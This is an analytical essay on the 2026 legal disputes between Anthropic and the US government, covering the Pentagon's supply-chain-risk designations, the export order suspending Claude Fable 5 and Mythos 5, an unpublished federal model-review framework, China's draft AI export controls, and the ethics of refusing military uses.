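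Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. It filed both cases on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed the "contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

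The laws are similar, but they differ in ways that mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
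| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry would let enemies plant malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Just Security found no public record of the Pentagon designating a company under this law before Anthropic. Lin held that the law deals with covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary committing sabotage. She reasoned that the government's reading would let an official designate any supplier that seemed too arrogant or difficult to trust.

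The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but in his letters he only asserted that none were available. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic was even harder to defend. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban and did not try to justify it. Its lawyers had also told the court that the formal designation was much narrower, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under the designation, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing Pentagon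 software. Yet Hegseth never withdrew the post announcing the ban, and at an earlier hearing the government had declined to agree to an order against it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

The most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the timing, the insults in the two posts and Michael's complaints about the press. She also noted that the government feared Anthropic might secretly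 alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the government's concern, accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected the company.

Lin's evidence that speech was one motive is strong. It is less clear whether the government would have acted without it, because Michael's memo also cites Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a source of risk, and Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract clause. The case for retaliation is most convincing for the measures that went furthest beyond the contract, such as requiring the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, which a dispute over military terms does not explain.

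Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary, lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

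Katsas, joined by Rao, read section 4713 much more broadly. In the majority's view, training Claude to refuse certain tasks could amount to "manipulating" a product's design to "deny" some of its functions, even though Anthropic does it openly. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The absence of a remote kill switch did not help the company, because the Pentagon will need new versions of any model it uses, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one.

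The wording of the law supports this reading. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where eight years earlier it had written "an adversary" and "subvert". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are therefore compatible on the meaning of the two laws.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover Anthropic's conduct. In the definition, words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" come just before "manipulate", so she concluded that Congress had deceptive, subversive acts in mind. She would not have applied the law to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach". Her dissent also said that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands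 or risk the same designation.

Henderson's warning points to the main weakness of the majority's interpretation. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the law also covers OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the Secretary can choose which of them to exclude. Section 4713 guards against this by requiring the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude. A Secretary could give the same reason for excluding almost any supplier with many customers in the defence industry.

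The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the President's order to all agencies and the ban on doing business with Anthropic, both of which look like punishment. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which follows more naturally from a failed negotiation. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Michael's memo was the main support for both designations, and the judges drew different conclusions from it.

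They also differed on whether the government could act before giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days before her ruling, which held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the same court accepted that urgency allowed notice afterwards. That was a generous view of the urgency, given that Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with the company the day after the designation. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and asked Hegseth to reconsider, and he refused in June. The majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

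Politics explains the split only partly, at best. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

### Appeals still to come

The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work. It does not revive the President's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's wider ban, which Lin found unlawful. A bank or a hospital can therefore use Claude without endangering a defence contract, but a company building a system for the Pentagon cannot bring in Anthropic as a subcontractor.

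In the appeals court, fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired officers, civil liberties organisations and Catholic theologians. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the court's decision troubling because it leaves government contractors unsure what might count as a risk. CCIA, a technology industry association, was not a neutral observer, since it had joined one of the briefs for Anthropic.

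On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that the legislative history of the 2018 law points to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considered a rehearing likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to step in. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the court's docket.

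The California case may also continue. In April the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still paused when Lin issued her final decision in August.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise or whether a private company should set them. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue publicly for its limits, and the same reasoning would protect a company that campaigned for fully autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit left it to the Secretary to weigh a new technology's risks and did not rule on whether he had weighed them well. Winning every remaining appeal would not give Anthropic a right to make the Pentagon accept its terms.

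## How much of the choice belongs to the company's home government?

The Pentagon fought Anthropic over the US military's own use of Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's newest models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone.

The US government has used an export control, which can stop a company from serving a foreign customer but cannot require it to accept one. American AI companies therefore still choose their foreign users, but only from those the government allows. Since August, it has been hard to tell which users those are, because the White House finished its rules for releasing advanced models but declined to publish them.

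### What counts as an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs much of the American system through the Export Administration Regulations. If the department refuses a required licence, the company cannot legally make the export.

The regulations cover knowledge as well as objects, so an engineer who emails a controlled design to Toronto has exported it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving the design to a Canadian colleague in Texas also counts as exporting it to Canada, unless the colleague is a permanent US resident. The department can also impose a licence requirement without writing a new regulation, by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for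 Frontier AI* that the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

These rules suit chips, because someone has to ship them to the customer. A hosted model stays on the company's own servers, and customers send it questions and receive answers over the internet. Lawyers disagree about what, if anything, the company exports when the customer is foreign.

| Possible export | Fit with the regulations | Whom a control would stop |
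|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Good, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model | Foreign employees who handle the weights, but not ordinary customers |
| Particular answers, such as help with a cyberweapon | Arguable, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who could get such answers |
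| Any use of the running model | Poor, since foreign use of online software has not traditionally counted | Every foreign user |

Anthropic understood the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to cover any use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a good case that such broad coverage stretched the law. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who chats with Claude doesn't see its weights or source code.

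The government could reply that a determined user can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay draws an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy works well for a Canadian accountant using Claude, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to build a copy. A rule against distillation would not need to cover ordinary users like the accountant.

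The provisions cited in the letter also fit badly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence use was at issue. The House of Representatives also seems to have doubted that existing law reached this far, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access. But Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal authority plausible.

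### The order of 12 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to set out a milder approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

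According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the review period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. The article also describes a 5 June directive instructing agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. So within a few days, the administration had moved to free itself from the companies' rules and to help choose their other customers.

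On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

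Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in that time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Other Claude models kept working.

Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* gives a convincing explanation of why the government responded to a safety problem by restricting access by nationality. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans. When Anthropic did not, officials had no quick legal way to order a domestic shutdown. The emergency economic powers require a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, not withdraw them. Officials could use export law immediately, and that law distinguishes foreigners from Americans.

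Anthropic and the government then negotiated in private for two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait, as did ENISA, which Anthropic had invited at the start of the month. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

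In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presented these as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals. That may be accurate, but the government had just switched off the company's best products, so Anthropic was not in a strong position to propose less. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

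Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, as the law firm HSF Kramer noticed. This smaller change may matter more to foreigners. In June, Anthropic's American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, so they had a reason to want the order lifted. If the company becomes able to identify users' nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners.

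### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without being ordered to. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the episode as evidence that the government now approves new models one at a time.

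Public accounts differ on who picked the partners. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, described them as vetted by the federal government, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI also said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

Its replacement is largely unknown. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, but would not describe it. The official reportedly added that it was unclassified, but that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Four days later the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued for its release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has shared the framework with selected AI companies while withholding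 its terms, participants and legal basis from the public and Congress.

The lawsuit has produced little so far. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then reached an agreement with the government over the records, but by early November the administration was declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

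There is a reasonable argument for keeping the tests secret, as the executive order already does, because an attacker could learn from a published list what the government does not check. But Protect Democracy asked only for the procedure, such as who takes part and how the government helps select trusted partners, and it is hard to see how knowing how to appeal would help an attacker. Secrecy also favours some companies over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large developers have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

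Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. This is the most important unknown for those governments, and a British or Japanese official negotiating with Anthropic or OpenAI can't find out the answer. If the framework does prevent sharing, the companies' own criteria for choosing partners matter much less than they appear to.

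### An elected government with no published standard

People who favour government control see it as the ordinary way for a democracy to handle a strategic asset. Voters can remove a president, but they did not elect the executives who decided in April which organisations could use Mythos Preview. A president's officials also have intelligence about foreign threats that no company has. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their paper is about protecting the laboratories, but much the same reasoning applies to the laboratories' choice of customers.

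David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the June order on narrower grounds. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models already on sale could do the same things. Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading. Still, officials who receive a warning from a company as technically capable as Amazon have to decide what to do before they know what the investigation will find.

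Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but its statement announcing the shutdown said this should happen through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein called the actual order a "standardless export letter", based on contested facts and personality conflicts, and sent while Anthropic was still in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, which casts doubt on whether those abilities were the reason for the order.

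Two weeks later, OpenAI had to delay its launch even though it had given the Pentagon the contract terms it wanted. This makes a simple vendetta less likely, but it makes the lack of a standard more obvious. One company received an emergency order and the other a request, and neither the public nor, apparently, other developers could tell what a company had to do to avoid both.

Critics on the left and the right describe the result as an unofficial licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing authority would. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. The description is accurate in practice, if not in law. A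 developer may still legally refuse to take part, but the government has already shut down a competitor's models in an evening.

The courts have not been much of a check. An article in Just Security predicted that judges would immediately frustrate any mandatory licensing scheme that lacked a basis in statute. That may be right, but judges can act only if someone sues, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has good reasons not to. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's actions, but it chose to negotiate over Fable. HSF Kramer suggests to other businesses that cooperation may work faster than litigation. It was a customer that sued, on 23 June. Legion, a legal technology firm whose Canadian staff had lost access, argued among other things that the government had no power to restrict what amounts to information. The government lifted the controls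 a week later.

Secret discretion is also easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who approves early access for one party's national committee but not the other's. Abuse aimed at a foreign country would be easier to get away with, since fewer American voters would care. For example, an administration in a trade dispute with Canada could delay Canadian agencies' access to a model and call the delay a security review. There is no evidence that this has happened, but because these decisions are currently made in secret, there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

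Most of these critics want Congress to write the rules. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department first publish criteria for restricting a model already in use, and that Congress then put them into law. It objects that the department suspended the whole model for all foreign nationals without ever tying its June order to a specific prohibited use. The government restricted a very broad group of users, when restricting particular uses might have dealt with the danger.

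### Allied defenders shut out

European politicians of nearly every political persuasion attacked the order. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call". The French parliamentarian Philippe Latombe saw it as proof that Washington was willing to use a "kill switch" against Europe.

Christakis, who teaches at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the kill-switch theory because the models became unavailable in Chicago as well as in Paris. He makes a better criticism, that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat. It barred a French or British specialist protecting a hospital's network but not an American cybercriminal. A former US official made a similar complaint to *The New York Times*, calling it "absurd" to allow exports of advanced AI chips to China while stopping a Canadian in the United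 States from using a leading model.

Nationality is sometimes useful evidence of risk. A government might reasonably worry more about a Russian intelligence officer using Mythos than a Canadian one. The June order treated Canadians and Russians alike. If it was meant to protect allies as well as the United States, it was badly designed to protect the allies. More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the US government to withdraw it within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

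The order may also have encouraged foreign customers to look elsewhere. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) warned that unpredictable restrictions would push companies and governments toward Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price is weak evidence of what governments will buy, but the senators' reasoning is sound. A bank that builds its defences on a model has to consider whether it could lose access at short notice, as happened with American models in June.

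### China's draft controls

A customer who switches to a Chinese supplier may face restrictions from the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. In the meantime, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of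 Chinese AI* (2026).

The Chinese draft would not restrict access over the internet, which the American order cut off, so a German firm could keep using a Chinese model that way. The draft would matter more to governments and armies that want to install a model on their own servers. A Chinese developer would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model for a foreign defence ministry, unless the model was already public.

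China has also published a list that foreign buyers can read before signing a contract, and the United States has not done the same with its framework. Buyers cannot tell much from the list about how Beijing would decide individual applications, and Beijing can put pressure on its companies in other ways. But American companies that defend their choice of users in the name of democracy are in an awkward position, because a buyer can learn more about export rules from an authoritarian government's draft than from the American government's finished framework.

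### Elected by whom?

Government control partly answers the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic. Americans can vote against a president who restricts the wrong models or shares them with the wrong allies, and their representatives can change the law. The answer is weaker while the rules are secret, because voters cannot judge decisions they don't know about. In their letter, the senators had to ask the administration which officials make these decisions, under what legal authority, and whether a company can appeal. Publishing the framework and putting it into law would fix most of this problem for Americans.

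Moving the decision from Anthropic to the US government would do much less for people outside the United States than for Americans. A nurse in Lyon, for example, has no vote in Anthropic's boardroom or in US elections, so the decision would be no more accountable to her. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls a similar problem from 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance of internet traffic, President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens. People elsewhere took this to mean that it applied to them, and many began to look for alternatives to American technology.

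Every country controls its exports without asking foreign buyers, and Germany doesn't need Brazil's consent to refuse it tanks. This is a fair defence of Washington's right to decide, and foreigners who object to the June order mostly accept that right. But a general-purpose AI model is more like a telephone network than a tank, because hospitals, banks and public offices build their daily work around it. A government that can withdraw it overnight has power over people to whom it owes no explanation.

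The US government's involvement can make the companies less accountable abroad. When Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos, a foreign agency that was turned away knew whom to persuade. In May, European officials still had no access. Anthropic had not published its reasons, and the US government reportedly opposed any expansion of access, so each could let the other take the blame.

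## Is refusing certain government uses a way of preventing harm?

A government can stop a company from serving foreign customers, but the company may also want to refuse its own government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, and it defends both refusals as ways to prevent harm. This defence is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance, but it is weaker in both cases now that the Pentagon has other suppliers.

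### The argument for refusing

The best case for a refusal of this kind has three general premises and one about Anthropic.

1. A maker who has good reason to think its product too unreliable for a lethal task should not supply it for that task.
2. A supplier who can foresee that a customer will use its product to wrong people, and supplies it anyway, shares responsibility for the wrong.
3. A private firm may decline business, as long as it breaks no law or promise.
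4. Anthropic has good reason to think Claude too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, and it can foresee that unrestricted access would lead to surveillance that wrongs people.
5. Anthropic therefore may refuse both uses, and should.

The freedom to decline business can make a refusal permissible, but it is not evidence that the refusal prevents any harm. It covers both a company that refuses out of concern for civilians and one that refuses because its owner dislikes the president.

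### What the maker knows

Anthropic trains Claude and studies its failures, so it should know more than most customers about the model's weaknesses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that language models can act on mistaken judgments, and that the risk grows when they work with little or no human supervision. Autonomous weapons are an extreme example of this risk.

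The government's own lawyers gave this argument some support while defending the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. At a hearing in July 2026, they said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A buyer who cannot fully test a product has more reason to listen when the maker says it isn't ready.

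Anthropic knows how Claude behaves, but it doesn't know the sensors, the weapon or the battlefield. It also cannot tell from its own tests whether an imperfect model would do worse than an exhausted crew. A developer's knowledge of its product most directly supports warning the customer, who could still decide to go ahead.

Refusal needs a further reason, and a good one in the case of weapons is that they can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A climber who buys a cheap rope against the shop's advice is the one at risk, but an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target may kill civilians. A maker who foresees this can't leave the whole decision to the customer.

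Outsiders still have to take much of Anthropic's claim on trust. The public statement in which Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms gives no error rates or test results, so it does not show how far Claude falls short or by what standard.

### Sharing in someone else's wrong

Philosophers have worked out in some detail when a supplier shares the blame for what a customer does. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. Two people who rob a bank together are not accomplices in this sense, because each is fully responsible for the robbery. Someone who pardons the robbers years later may have contributed nothing to it. Between these cases, the degree of complicity depends on how close the contribution was to the wrong, how easily the contributor could reverse it, and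 how often it happened.

A summary of their account, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, turns it into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew about both the contribution and the wrong. A bank teller who opens the safe at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no responsibility for it, and therefore no blame. Contributing to a wrong does not require sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, so a contributor who does not share it can still be to blame.

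Anthropic would therefore not escape blame by disapproving of a surveillance programme that it knowingly supplied, because signing a contract is voluntary even when refusing is expensive. It might have escaped blame if Defense Secretary Hegseth had carried out his threat to compel it to supply Claude, since its position would then have been much more like the teller's.

Criminal law can be harsher than this. *Against Accomplice Liability* describes a gun trader who sells a gun to a customer she knows plans to kill someone, though she does not want the victim to die. Under the rule the paper opposes, she is guilty of murder. A person can think that conviction is unjust and still think she did something terrible.

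The gun trader knows about a particular planned killing, but Anthropic knew nothing that specific. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a customer may want a right it doesn't plan to use. Anthropic also cannot see what the military does with Claude after delivery. It would probably bear much less blame for any one abuse than the gun trader would for the killing.

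But Anthropic's contribution is unusually hard to reverse. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, a study of the ethics of the arms trade, Christensen compares ways of supporting a rebel group. A state can recall its troops or jets if the rebels start killing civilians, but it cannot get back rifles it has sent them. Claude on a classified network is more like the rifles, because Anthropic cannot switch it off. A supplier that cannot stop misuse later has to be more careful about the initial terms.

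Christensen does not conclude that selling arms is wrong in itself, because states have a duty to protect people's right to physical safety and cannot do so without weapons. Somebody must therefore be allowed to sell weapons to them. If this is right, an AI company does nothing wrong merely by helping an army and needs a more specific reason to refuse.

Christensen argues that some weapons, such as landmines and nerve gas, kill too indiscriminately for anyone to use, and that it is wrong to profit from enabling their use. Christensen also argues that a supplier must not arm regimes that kill and injure their own citizens or attack other countries.

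An autonomous weapon that cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is flawed in some of the same ways as a landmine. Surveillance fits Christensen's account less well. Its main example of an oppressive regime is Uzbekistan, where the US State Department reported systematic torture in 2006. Compiling profiles of citizens from legally bought data is a much milder wrong, and some people would deny that it is wrong at all. The complicity argument is therefore weaker against a supplier of surveillance tools, unless the supplier has evidence that the government will abuse the people it watches.

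### A limit that should expire and one that might not

Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is that today's models are not reliable enough. He does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In the February statement he called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer is some evidence that the objection is sincere, since a company using reliability as a pretext would have little reason to help remove that pretext.

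If the weapons limit is really about reliability, it should end once someone shows that a model is reliable enough. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published a standard for this. A workable standard would set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks, compare that rate with the record of trained crews in similar conditions, and name a tester who is neither the seller nor the buyer. Without one, Anthropic could keep requiring more reliability, and the Pentagon could declare at any time that a model was reliable enough.

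Amodei also argued that autonomous weapons need proper oversight, because they cannot be trusted to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops do. Even a weapon that always hit its intended target might carry out an order that a soldier would have recognised as a crime. Better oversight could address this concern too. If Anthropic still refused once the weapons were accurate and properly overseen, it would need a different argument, for example that no machine should ever decide to kill a person. Many people believe this, but a company that builds language models has no special knowledge about it.

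The surveillance limit rests partly on how Claude behaves but mainly on a complaint about the law. Claude might collect more than its user intended, though engineers could fix that fault. The complaint about the law is that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little, but Amodei fears that AI can combine them into a full picture of anybody's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He wrote that where this is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

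A government that needs hundreds of analysts to follow a few thousand people will not follow everyone, even if the law allows it. AI removes that practical protection without any change in the law. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, which criticises both sides of the dispute, Rozenshtein (2026) agrees that "lawful" now covers much more surveillance than it used to.

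But anyone who says the law has not caught up is assuming how it ought to change. Amodei pointed out that the purchases have met opposition from both parties in Congress, so Congress knows about them, and they are still legal. Amodei sees this as a delay, but a defender of the purchases could argue that Congress has chosen to allow them. The defender might add, as Rozenshtein does, that AI analysis of public information may be just what intelligence agencies need to find real threats. The choice between these views depends on how much privacy people should give up for security, and knowing how Claude works does not help anyone decide that.

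This makes the surveillance limit a political judgment as well as a safety measure. It may still be a good judgment, even if it protects only Americans. But Anthropic cannot defend it by saying that the maker knows best, as it can with the weapons limit.

### The fighter-jet comparison

Rozenshtein argues that the military must control how it uses its tools. The article suggests that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then decide which missions the aircraft could fly.

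The comparison is a good argument against a supplier that approves missions one at a time, because that supplier would have a say in every operation. Anthropic's limits were standing terms that applied to all operations, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic reportedly offered to consider exceptions by telephone, but those exceptions would only have loosened the limits.

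A jet maker sets standing limits too, such as the speed above which the wings may fail. The weapons limit is similarly about what the product can safely do, but the surveillance limit is not, because Claude may be very good at surveillance. The surveillance limit is more like selling an aircraft on condition that it never flies over certain towns, even though it can. A manufacturer could have decent reasons for such a condition, but an air force could reasonably find it intrusive and buy a different aircraft.

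Rozenshtein accepts that result, concluding that Anthropic can keep its red lines, the Pentagon can find another vendor, and neither may compel the other. On this view, Anthropic did nothing wrong by insisting on its terms as long as it was willing to lose the sale, which it was.

Rozenshtein also offers a test for people who sympathise with Anthropic, in which a future president wants help with asylum applications or civil rights enforcement and xAI refuses to let the government use its models. Anyone who defends Anthropic's freedom to refuse has to allow xAI the same freedom, and the president the same right to take the contract elsewhere. They can still argue that xAI's refusal prevents no harm, but xAI would presumably disagree, and the dispute would then be mostly about asylum or civil rights rather than AI.

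### When the military depends on the tool

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court. In it, the institute argues that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the US government, according to O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*. The institute's Joel Thayer put the objection more carefully after Anthropic won in California. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

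This objection is stronger than the one about jets, because an army that has built its planning around one model cannot replace it quickly, so the freedom to buy elsewhere may not help much. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, has since called relying on a single model a mistake.

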